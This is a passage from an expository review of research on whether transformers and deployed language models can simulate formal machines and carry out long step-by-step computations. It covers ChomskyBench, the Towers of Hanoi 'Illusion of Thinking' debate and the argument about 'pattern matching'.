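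Hou and colleagues also trained models on ten random Turing machines with five states and 15 symbols each. Given a tape, the model had to write the tape that follows after one step. It did so almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. They tested only single steps, and acknowledge that errors could accumulate over a longer run.

Their theorem about Turing programs explains why random tapes are a favourable case. The model copies by finding the earlier place where the last n symbols occurred and writing whatever came next, so the proof requires that no sequence of n symbols occur twice on the tape. Random strings seldom break this rule if n is large enough, but a long row of blanks does. With a fixed alphabet, any tape that keeps growing eventually breaks it too.

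### Which chains of thought generalize

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked which chains of thought a transformer can learn from short examples and continue correctly on longer ones. They used the same idealized learner as Jiang and colleagues, which is sure to generalize if a C-RASP program can produce the chain of thought. They proved that with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, every decision problem solvable with such a chain of thought lies in TC⁰, the class that already limits a single pass without any chain of thought.

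The argument resembles the earlier one about palindromes. Apart from a few nearby symbols, a C-RASP program uses its input only through a fixed number of counts, whose values have only polynomially many combinations. Everything the program writes afterwards depends only on that combination. A threshold circuit can compute the counts in a few layers and look up the final answer in a table.

This is consistent with the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, which covers every recursively enumerable language over one letter, because TC⁰ here is non-uniform, meaning that no program has to generate the circuits. A one-letter language has only one string of each length, so the circuit for each length can store the answer. For languages with more letters, Jiang and colleagues need a special relative position encoding, which the new theorem excludes.

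The theorem thus separates what transformers can do from what they can reliably learn. Some transformer can track five cups through any list of swaps, as an earlier section described. But at step k it has to find the k-th swap, and the distance to it depends on the length of the input. Copying has the same difficulty. The theorem implies that the learner will fail again and again if test lengths grow fast enough relative to training lengths, but not that it will fail just beyond the training lengths.

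Kraus and colleagues propose two changes to the format. The first puts a unique signpost token after each input symbol, so that the chain of thought can refer to a square of the tape by name. The second records each change in a square's value instead of the value itself. Suppose a square starts with 0 and its recorded changes are 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. The square has become 1 twice and stopped being 1 once, so it now holds 1. The model only has to count the entries, whereas with a record of plain values it would have to find the latest one.

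They proved that, with both changes, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, using a chain of thought at most a constant factor longer than the computation. The vocabulary must grow with the input, so the result again applies to a family of models of increasing size. Kraus and colleagues point out that a real model needs only enough signposts for its window, about half as many as the window has tokens. A window of a million tokens would still need about 500,000 signposts, more than the entire vocabulary of most models.

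They tested the formats on transformers with 25 million weights, trained from scratch on lengths up to 30 or 50 and tested on up to twice that. On parity, a naive chain of thought failed on longer inputs, while the value-change format worked at twice the training length. In this format, the model alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has written one more token than the input has 1s. For 1101 it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last token is the answer. On the cup problem, signposts extended success to 1.7 times the training length, and both changes together did better still. These figures come from the best three random starts, so they reflect what training can achieve more than its usual result.

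### From small networks to pretrained models

In these experiments, researchers know which strings the network saw in training, so they can be certain that any longer string is new to it. They can't be as certain that a string is new to a large language model trained on much of the internet. Because the training runs are small, researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as the position encoding or the format of the chain of thought, to find the cause of a failure.

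A success proves that training can find suitable weights for that task, at least up to the tested length. A failure is weaker evidence, because the DeepMind researchers say they can't rule out suitable weights that their training procedure missed. On parity, for example, transformers performed close to chance in 2022 but later handled inputs twice the training length once they had a suitable chain of thought.

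Size is another reason for caution. The largest network described so far in this section had 150 million weights, while the model in Schuurmans's 2023 check had 3,600 times as many. FLaRe found little benefit from size, but it tested only small networks. The training data of large models also includes explanations of many algorithms. Butoi and colleagues ask why transformers do so much better on natural language than on formal languages.

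The experiments with a chain of thought also don't test whether a network can devise an algorithm. In each of them, a program that already solves the problem generates the training examples, so the network learns to carry out a known algorithm. A chatbot that receives an unfamiliar problem has to choose its own steps.

In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) connect the two settings by giving a pretrained model the same kind of training. They further trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights, on 18 tasks, including addition and knapsack problems. Python programs wrote the examples by printing every step as they ran. Each step first copied the values it needed from earlier in the text, so the model didn't have to find them and calculate with them at the same time.

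After training on 100,000 short additions, the model correctly solved 97 per cent of new short ones, 92.5 per cent of medium ones and 86.5 per cent of long ones. Two earlier formats designed for arithmetic reached 24 and 35 per cent on the long ones. On a task that needs recursion, accuracy on the longest inputs rose from 3 to 87 per cent with the extra training. Removing the copying step lowered accuracy on most tasks, in one case from 62 to about 31 per cent. The pretrained model therefore still needed a good format, and even with one, its accuracy usually fell as the inputs got longer.

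## Tests of deployed models at each level of the hierarchy

The networks in the previous section learned each task from many examples. Deployed models are already trained, so researchers usually describe a machine or a grammar in the prompt and ask what it does. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the broadest test of this kind, ChomskyBench. It covers every level of the hierarchy, including type 0, which the earlier benchmarks for small networks left out.

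### ChomskyBench

Dong and colleagues' benchmark has 115 tasks: 24 regular, 29 deterministic context-free, 15 nondeterministic context-free, 27 type-1 and 20 type-0. About 15 per cent come from textbooks, and the team wrote the rest. Answers can have several parts, and a program checks each one. The benchmark reports accuracy, the share of answers with every part right, and the pass ratio, the average share of parts that are right.

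One task describes a linear bounded automaton for palindromes of even length and asks the model to run it on abba. The machine is supposed to replace the first a with X, move to the right end and replace the last a with Z. It then returns and marks the two b's the same way, with Y and W. The model must report the number of steps, the final state, the number of X's and Y's, and the number of Z's and W's.

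The published rules for this machine contain a mistake. State q1, which looks for the last a, has two entries for reading an a. One moves right, and the other writes Z and turns back. No state has an entry for reading a Z or a W. If the machine starts on the first letter of abba, no sequence of choices leads it to the accepting state. The checking program uses the head's earlier movements to choose between the conflicting entries, but the rules in the prompt don't mention those movements.

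One group of researchers wrote the tasks, another wrote the checking programs, and the team kept only tasks on which the two agreed. That procedure missed this error. A single example can't show how many tasks have similar errors, but any such error would count against a model that follows the rules exactly.

Dong and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, taking one answer per task at temperature zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of them, and its last row gives the average over all 12.

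| Model | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Nondeterministic context-free | Type 1 | Type 0 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 13.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 21.7 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 10.3 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
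| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 17.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| All 12 models | 22.4 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 15.3 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best, with a pass ratio of 56.3 per cent. This was twice its accuracy, so many of its wrong answers were partly right. Both scores dropped sharply for all the models as the inputs got longer.

### Does accuracy fall from level to level?

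Of the 12 models that Dong and colleagues tested, only Qwen3-235B did worse at every step up the hierarchy, so their results don't support their claim of "a sharp, monotonic decrease in performance". GPT-5 got 6.9 per cent of the deterministic context-free tasks right and 21.7 per cent of the type-0 tasks. DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the regular tasks, and seven models did better on type 0 than on type 1. Dong and colleagues illustrate the decrease with o3's scores of 28.6, 25.0 and 21.7 per cent on the last three levels, but leave out its lowest score, 20.7 per cent on the deterministic context-free tasks.

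On average, models did best on regular tasks and worst on types 1 and 0, but each score rests on few tasks. GPT-5's 21.7 per cent on type 0 matches 5 right answers out of 23, which gives a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The number of tasks is also unclear. The percentages for the last three levels fit 21, 28 and 23 tasks instead of the 15, 27 and 20 listed. That would make 125 tasks in total, but the overall scores fit 115. With 125 tasks, o3's overall accuracy would be 25.6 per cent.

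### More attempts and the causes of failure

Dong and colleagues also asked DeepSeek V3.1 for 32 answers to each question. Taking the most common answer raised its accuracy from 12.5 to 17.4 per cent. Counting a question as solved if any of the 32 answers was right raised accuracy to 39.1 per cent, with 30.4 per cent on type 0 and only 13.6 per cent on regular tasks. Each doubling of the number of answers added about five points. They estimate that 90 per cent accuracy would take more than 10,000 answers per question if that pace continued.

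Picking out the right answer also requires a program that can check it. In the palindrome task, that program runs the machine itself, so it could have given the answer without the model. Letting DeepSeek V3.1 reason longer did less than extra attempts. Its accuracy in thinking mode was 13.9 per cent, and its accuracy on type-1 tasks fell from 9.1 to 3.6 per cent.

To find out why models fail, Dong and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.1 grade wrong answers from seven models on a scale from 1 to 5. The models scored between 3.7 and 4.4 for understanding the terminology but only between 3.0 and 4.0 for applying the transition rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models understand the tasks but make mistakes in carrying them out, for example by losing track of the current state, the depth of nesting or several counts at once. DeepSeek V3.1 had solved only one task in eight itself, so the exact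 grades deserve little weight.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives firmer evidence for the same conclusion. Reasoning models received a complete algorithm for each of two puzzles, including the Towers of Hanoi, and still failed at roughly the same puzzle size as without it. If finding the method had been the main obstacle, the algorithm should have helped.

### A language's level and a question's difficulty

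A level of the hierarchy describes a whole language, usually with infinitely many strings, while a test question is about one string, or one machine with one input. At the type-0 level, no algorithm can decide for every machine and every input whether the machine halts. But a ChomskyBench question at that level is about what a particular machine does on a particular input, and a program can check the answer by running the machine. The programs for the benchmark's tasks took less than a millisecond at every level, including type 0.

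Simulating a machine that halts takes a finite number of steps, whatever type of language the machine recognizes. The difficulty depends on the number of steps and how hard each one is to get right. If a model makes a mistake on 1 step in 100, it will correctly simulate a Turing machine that halts after 8 steps about 92 per cent of the time. It will correctly simulate a finite automaton reading a string of 500 letters, which takes 500 steps, less than 1 per cent of the time. The finite automaton is far harder for the model in this example, even though regular languages are the simplest type in the hierarchy.

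Problems at the same level of the hierarchy can take very different amounts of work. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave models a randomly generated context-free grammar and a string of up to 50 symbols, and asked whether the grammar generates the string. The standard parsing method takes time proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length. That is about 1,250 units of work for 10 rules and 5 symbols, and 62.5 million for 500 rules and 50 symbols.

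Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them, including o3 and o4-mini in spring 2025, scored close to chance on the larger grammars. The reasoning models also produced fewer reasoning tokens as the questions got harder. In the chains of thought that Petty and colleagues could read, models switched from parsing algorithms to guessing.

Even the number of states in an automaton can be a misleading guide to how hard it is for a language model to follow. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked models to follow finite automata whose rules had the form "From cat, on action red, go to desk". One automaton had 2 states and 40 actions, and another had 40 states and 2 actions, so both had 80 rules. The two-state automaton is simpler in theory, because one bit is enough to remember its state. But after 50 steps, Google's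 Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about half the time on the two-state automaton and every time on the 40-state one.

Samiei and colleagues suggest that the hard part is finding the right rule. Each state in the two-state automaton has 40 very similar-looking rules, while each state in the other automaton has only two. Performance fell sharply when models had to take two actions per turn instead of one, but it recovered considerably when they could write down the state between the two actions.

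### Running a machine step by step

Some tests use systems powerful enough for any computation and count how many steps a model gets right. Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, used tag systems that delete two symbols per step, the kind that Cocke and Minsky proved universal. One of their examples has the rules A → EDABC, B → D, C → EEEDD, D → BC and E → D. From BAEEC it runs as follows:

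BAEEC ⇒ EECD ⇒ CDD ⇒ DEEEDD ⇒ EEDDBC ⇒ …

The system halts after 18 steps, when only one symbol is left. Wu and colleagues generated 100 such systems and asked models to write out every string for up to 30 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on 94 of the systems, compared with 69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 26 for GPT-4.1 and 7 for o3-mini. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro continue on ten systems until it made its first mistake, which came between step 16 and step 683, depending on the system.

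Wu and colleagues attribute the eventual failure to the model being autoregressive, but that explanation does not suffice, because the models that passed the exhaustive checks were autoregressive too. Those models received prompts from a fixed list, whereas in Wu and colleagues' test the text before each step keeps changing and growing, so no finite list of correct replies covers runs of every length.

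*An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) tested models on 116 random Turing machines that halt after 8 to 128 steps. The prompt turns each step into a rewriting rule, such as "replace Q0S1 with S0Q0", as in the proof that grammars can simulate Turing machines. The model performs one replacement per reply, and the run ends at the model's first mistake.

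Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best, but on machines that run for at least 60 steps, fewer than a quarter of its runs were still free of errors at step 60. This implies an average error rate of at least 2.3 per cent per step, more than ten times its rate of about 0.2 per cent on the tag systems. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, completed any run of 128 steps. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from March and April 2026, did not. They are the newest models tested in this section, so none of the results describe the strongest models of late 2026.

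Lima and colleagues used the providers' default settings, apart from the temperature and the random seed. Judging by the token counts, GPT-5.4 probably wrote only about a fifth as much per reply as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its poor result may be partly due to a default setting that allows little reasoning. Longer replies didn't always mean better results, since DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote more per reply than Gemini but failed sooner.

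Lima and colleagues also tried sending the model only the instructions, the rules and the current tape at each step, without the earlier conversation. Accuracy was lower, even though this prompt contains everything the step requires. They think that the earlier steps work as examples for the later ones. Keeping the earlier steps is expensive because the model has to reread the whole conversation at every step. The 116 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $199 with the full history and $71 without it.

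Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, also found that a model needs its own earlier text. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, compute MD5, a function that turns a message into a 128-bit digest by updating four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds. Exact tools did the arithmetic, so the model only had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy the numbers from one call to the next.

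The model returned the correct digest in 21 of 34 completed runs. Another 71 runs with the same provider never produced a digest, although some of those were development runs that the researchers had aborted. The success rate was therefore between 20 and 62 per cent, depending on how many of the 71 runs count as failures, which corresponds to roughly one failure per 120 to 400 calls. In seven of the failed runs, the model skipped from round 39 to round 48. When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, the success rate fell sharply.

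The tests used only messages of at most 55 bytes. The set of all such messages paired with their digests is finite and therefore regular, which puts it at the lowest level of the hierarchy. In practice a model still has to compute the digest, and a single wrong bit in an intermediate step almost always makes the result wrong.

### One call for every operation

Qiao and colleagues, who proved that a fixed transformer is not universal but an agent built from transformers can be, also compared the two on arithmetic. They used 1,300 expressions with 1 to 30 operators. A single model had to return the result in one reply. The agent used the same model but kept the expression in a memory outside it. In each round, one call chose the next operator, another computed that one operation, and a simple tool wrote the result back. For 15/5 + 19/3, the memory changed like this:

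15/5 + 19/3 ⇒ 3 + 19/3 ⇒ 3 + (19/3) ⇒ 28/3

In the second round, the agent reduces 19/3, which is already in lowest terms, so the only change is that 19/3 now counts as a finished number instead of an operation.

On expressions with 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than the single model by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air, all models from 2024 or 2025. On short expressions, the agent sometimes only matched the single model or did worse, because each extra call can introduce a mistake, and a wrong number in the memory affects all later rounds.

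With GLM-4.5-Air, the agent got 83 per cent of all expressions right and the single model got 73 per cent. The agent made 126 mathematical mistakes, compared with 341 for the single model, but 90 of its answers broke the required format or ran out of space, compared with 11 for the single model.

The comparison somewhat favored the agent, which could write up to 512 tokens in every call, while the single model's whole reply was limited to 1,024. An expression with 30 operators takes 60 calls, so the agent could write up to 30 times as much. For GLM-4.5-Air, this can't explain most of the difference, because at most 11 of the single model's 352 failures came from reaching the token limit.

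The experiment also doesn't test the theorems, because the failures they guarantee start only at far greater lengths, and Qiao and colleagues present it only as an illustration. The experiment is evidence that a model makes fewer mistakes when each call involves only a small part of a long calculation.

### Writing a program instead

A model that works through a computation in its chain of thought has to get every step right. If it instead writes a program for a computer to run, it only has to get the program right, and the program's length doesn't depend on how many steps the computation takes. Running a program is also much faster. On average, o3 spent 40 seconds on each type-0 task in ChomskyBench and 77 seconds on each type-1 task, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 took almost six minutes on a type-1 task. Dong and colleagues calculate that the models were between 10,000 and 350,000 times slower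 than ordinary programs.

Two things change at once when a model switches from reasoning in words to writing code: it expresses the solution differently, and something else carries it out. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two by testing three methods on 40 kinds of algorithmic problems, from arithmetic to scheduling-like optimization:

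| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in ordinary language | 17.2% |
| The model writes a Python program and works out its result itself | 17.4% |
| Python runs that same program | 48.8% |

Writing code barely changed a model's accuracy when the model had to execute the code itself, but running the code in Python almost tripled accuracy. In 33 per cent of all cases, Python got the right answer from a program that the model had executed wrongly, while the reverse happened in 1.6 per cent. So a model usually couldn't follow its own correct program to the end. These are averages over six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may be much better at following their own programs.

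Some of the gain may also come from the libraries for numerical work and optimization that the programs could use. A single line of code can call a solver that performs thousands of operations, more than a model could be expected to carry out in text.

Even with Python, more than half of the answers were wrong, so choosing and writing the right program remains a large part of the problem.

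## Whether "only pattern matching" sets a limit

Critics often explain mistakes like those in the previous section by saying that language models only match patterns and therefore can't reason. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described the science as far from settled. The dispute continues partly because "pattern matching" can mean two very different things.

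### A single match and repeated rewriting

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle from an earlier section, in which a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one, illustrates both meanings. This is the solution for three disks, with bars between the pegs and the top disk of each peg written last:

321|| ⇒ 32||1 ⇒ 3|2|1 ⇒ 3|21| ⇒ |21|3 ⇒ 1|2|3 ⇒ 1||32 ⇒ ||321

A system could produce this line with a single match, because the question resembles one it has seen before with this answer. The match can be flexible enough to recognize the puzzle when the disks become books, but the line for three disks doesn't contain the solution for five.

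A system could also produce the line by alternating between two rules:

- Move disk 1 to the next peg, in the order left, right, middle, left.
- Make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is.

Each rule matches part of the current string and replaces it, and the string serves as the memory. A type-0 grammar also works by repeated rewriting. The same two rules solve the Tower of Hanoi for any odd number of disks. With an even number, disk 1 cycles through the pegs in the opposite direction.

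### The argument from universality

The argument that pattern matching is no obstacle to reasoning has five steps:

1. A type-0 grammar only matches patterns and replaces them.
2. Type-0 grammars generate exactly the languages that Turing machines recognize, so some finite list of rules can carry out any computation of a Turing machine.
3. According to the Church-Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out every effective method, including methods for checking a proof or searching for a plan.
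4. Some list of rules therefore does each of these things by matching and replacing alone.
5. So if all we know about a system is that it matches and replaces, we can't conclude that it is unable to do them.

This refutes the critics if by "pattern matching" they mean repeated rewriting, and if reasoning means reaching conclusions by an effective method. It doesn't refute the view that reasoning also requires understanding. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers Chinese messages by following a rule book without knowing any Chinese, is an argument about understanding, so proving that the rule book is universal can't settle it.

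The argument also fails for a single match, because the power in step 2 comes from repetition and memory. As an earlier section explained, a transformer that answers in a single pass almost certainly can't follow five cups through swap lists of every length. Critics who think models rely on single matches are therefore right that this would limit them, but experiments are needed to find out whether models do.

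Even for repeated rewriting, the argument does not rule out three kinds of failure. Training may not have given the model the right rules, so that its method works only for small stacks. The model may have learned the right rules and still misplace a disk on move 90. Or it may stop after 100 moves and write "and so on".

### Puzzles of increasing size

The best-known evidence for the critics comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

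| Puzzle | Task at size N | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | move N disks | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty square | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | ferry N actors and their N agents, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for N = 3 |
| Blocks World | rearrange N stacked blocks into a given pattern | varies |

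The experiments covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without a long chain of thought, as well as o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and Claude and DeepSeek's models could use up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move.

On small puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did at least as well as the reasoning models. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead, and beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. For the reasoning models, this collapse began at seven or eight disks in the Towers of Hanoi, at 24 moves in Checker Jumping and at only 11 moves in River Crossing. Their chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got larger, then became shorter near the collapse, even though most of the token budget was still unused.

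The strongest sign of single matches is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and so were rare in the models' training data. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the results as a sign that such models are very unlikely to lead to general intelligence, but conceded that many people also fail at the Towers of Hanoi with eight disks.

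The sharpness of the collapse is weaker evidence than it looks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a model that always makes a mistake on 1 move in 200 would seem to hit a wall:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

However, a constant error rate doesn't explain all the failures. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. A slow build-up of small risks also can't explain a failure on the fifth move of River Crossing.

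### The replies

The most widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Claude Opus wrote most of it, and according to The Decoder, Lawsen was surprised at how many people took the joke paper seriously. Three of its objections still deserve an answer.

One objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Another is that Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks needs some 82,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, which is over the limit, and that some models stop by choice. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", and the software engineer Sean Goedecke also says that models give up past ten disks. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct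 one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

In response, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result still holds because the models start to fail on smaller puzzles. The eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, and the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. The programs that models wrote for Lawsen are evidence that they have the rules in some form. But as Shojaee and colleagues point out, standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one may be a single pattern match.

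Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they asked for only a few moves at a time, which avoids long outputs, the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth in legal moves that made no progress.

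In River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had great difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With room for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so repeating a short rule for 197 crossings is enough. With room for three there is no such routine, so the model has to search for a solution. Puzzles with 100 pairs must be at least as rare on the web as puzzles with five, so rarity can't be the main reason River Crossing is hard. It seems to matter more whether there is a simple rule that the model can find and repeat.

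### Later models and longer runs

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how long models can keep applying a rule they already know. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, and the model had to look up one word after another and keep a running total. If errors are independent, as in the earlier calculation, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake at 99 per cent accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent, so a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible.

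Almost all the models got the first step right, but without a chain of thought DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps in one reply. The reasoning model R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 3,000 steps. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into a model's earlier replies, its later accuracy dropped, though reasoning models were mostly unaffected.

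For the million-move Hanoi run described earlier, Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, without a long chain of thought. Its error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. The model was applying a fixed rule to a short string, and a larger puzzle only meant applying the rule more times.

Splitting the puzzle into single moves works less well for Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, also supplied the strategy and asked for one move per call. Most moves were nearly always right, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few of them wrong more than half the time, so voting selected the wrong answer. Different models failed on different moves. When they failed, they had usually chosen a legal move but miscopied the board, dropping or adding a checker in a long row of the same colour. The trained transformers described in an earlier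 section had similar trouble copying repeated symbols.

Pushkin and Abbé then had the models predict eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, and took a vote among the overlapping predictions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of up to 288 moves and 80 per cent of those with 323. In the Apple study, the models' accuracy collapsed at 24 moves, but they had to write the whole solution in one reply.

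Newer models also do better without such help. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable on River Crossing at levels where the other models often collapsed. Gemini 3 Pro also succeeds at block-stacking problems, partly because it uses its chain of thought as working memory while tracing the blocks of a tower, according to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026).

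*The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) reports less favourable results. Models working without tools fell below 50 per cent accuracy after 19 to 31 steps of tracking a changing state. Extra training on ideal solutions raised accuracy by less than three percentage points, which Yiu takes as a sign of an architectural ceiling. GPT-5's 2,100 steps on the running total suggest that any such ceiling depends heavily on the kind of step.

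The same weakness appears on a larger scale in real work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) has 77 long tasks for agents working at a computer's command line. GPT-6 Astra did best, and GPT-5.6, in second place, completed only 32. Several other models made substantial progress on tasks they didn't finish.

### Texts made of nonsense words

The puzzles test whether a model can repeat an exact step. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) studied how much a model can do by recognizing patterns. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a text with invented ones, but kept the word order, grammatical words, endings such as -ing and any numbers. Then they asked models to translate the result into English.

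The sentence "He dragged a second chair" was rewritten as "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Nobody could translate that on its own, but a model given a paragraph of similar nonsense around it produced "He dragged a spare chair". A model also turned a garbled passage on American law into an accurate account of how federal law overrides state law, though it wrote about labels on cigarettes where the original had labels on hearing aids. Gemini 3 Pro could still reconstruct the passage when every content word was replaced with BLANK.

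That passage came from a published paper, so the model may have seen it. To rule this out, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also used a sports report from the same day. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized American football from just two numbers, a player's 88 catches for 884 yards. It recovered a one-year contract for 12 million dollars, but named the wrong teams and turned years of "relative mediocrity" into years of "steady growth". In another test, o3 translated a question about whether Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw into a question about the flavouring MSG. When the nonsense text included the word "Netherlands", its answer was about Dutch smoked beef.

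They measured success by turning each original and each translation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and comparing the two lists. A similarity of 1 means the lists are identical. They did this for the examples and for 150 other 250-word passages from fiction, podcasts and scripts, and they describe the measure as rough. An embedding mostly captures the topic, so a translation can score well even if it reverses the main claim. Their plot also has no baseline, such as the similarity of two unrelated sports reports. A full account of the results is still to come, so the examples show what models can do but not how often they do it.

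Even so, the examples count against the idea that models only repeat stored text, because nobody had written these sentences before. A match can combine dozens of weak clues, none of which would be enough alone. But a model can do well on this task by getting the gist right, whereas a single wrong symbol ruins a long computation. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 write a chain of thought, the tests also don't show how much they could do in a single pass.

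Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reply to critics that human thought is pattern matching too. Adults who can define an even number still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd one. In their view, people manage mathematics and science with the help of tools such as numerals, diagrams and written language. If so, a person who does long division on paper is repeatedly rewriting, with the paper as memory.

### When a formalism rules nothing out

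The argument from universality also has the opposite weakness, which linguists discovered in their own field in the 1970s. Many of them at the time described languages with transformational grammars, which Chomsky had set out in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Such a grammar first builds a sentence structure with rewriting rules, then applies transformations that move, add or delete parts of it. For example, one transformation turns "you will read the book" into "will you read the book?"

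Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie proved that transformational grammars can generate every recursively enumerable language. *The Continuing Importance of Peters and Ritchie* (Stirk, 1990) reports that their paper circulated widely in photocopies before it appeared in 1973. If the rewriting rules may be type-1, the idea is the same as in the earlier argument with the symbol #. The rules generate each sentence with enough padding to hold the scratch work, and the transformations delete the padding.

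Linguists wanted a theory of which languages are possible human languages. The claim that every human language has a transformational grammar excludes almost nothing, because the set of strings of a's of prime length also has one, as does the set of descriptions of Turing machines that halt. In *Restrictions on transformational grammars reducing the generative power*, Janssen and colleagues (1977) required that a program be able to decide whether a sentence belongs to a language. They concluded that transformational grammars were too powerful and looked for ways to restrict them.

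Not everyone thought the theorem mattered so much. *Grammaire Formelle, Grammaire Générative et Grammaire* (1989) argues that mathematics can't be expected to reveal deep properties of human language, although linguists still need it to study their own formalisms. The theorem is also about the formalism as a whole. A particular transformational grammar of English can still be wrong, because it generates some sentences and not others.

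Much the same holds for language models. The statement that some transformer can simulate any Turing machine concerns all possible weights, so it is true whether a particular model can move 20 disks or only three. The exhaustive checks described earlier concern one set of weights, but they do not fix the prompt. Any failure is therefore compatible with the claim that the prompt was at fault.

Universality is also very common. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists PowerPoint animations (provided someone keeps clicking), the card game Magic: The Gathering and the web-page styling language CSS. A system can therefore be universal without being good at a practical task such as planning a journey.

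A theory of human language is supposed to rule things out, whereas a computer is more useful the fewer computations it rules out. Universality is therefore a good answer to the claim that a system of matching and replacing could never carry out some computation, but it is little help in predicting what a particular model will do.

### Steps, memory and error rate

A more informative claim would state how many steps a model can carry out, what memory it uses, how often it makes a mistake and where the rules come from. One such claim is "GPT-5 can keep a running total for about 2,100 steps with an even chance of success, if the prompt contains the dictionary." It predicts, for example, a success rate of about 1 in 1,000 for runs ten times as long, so an experiment could prove it wrong.

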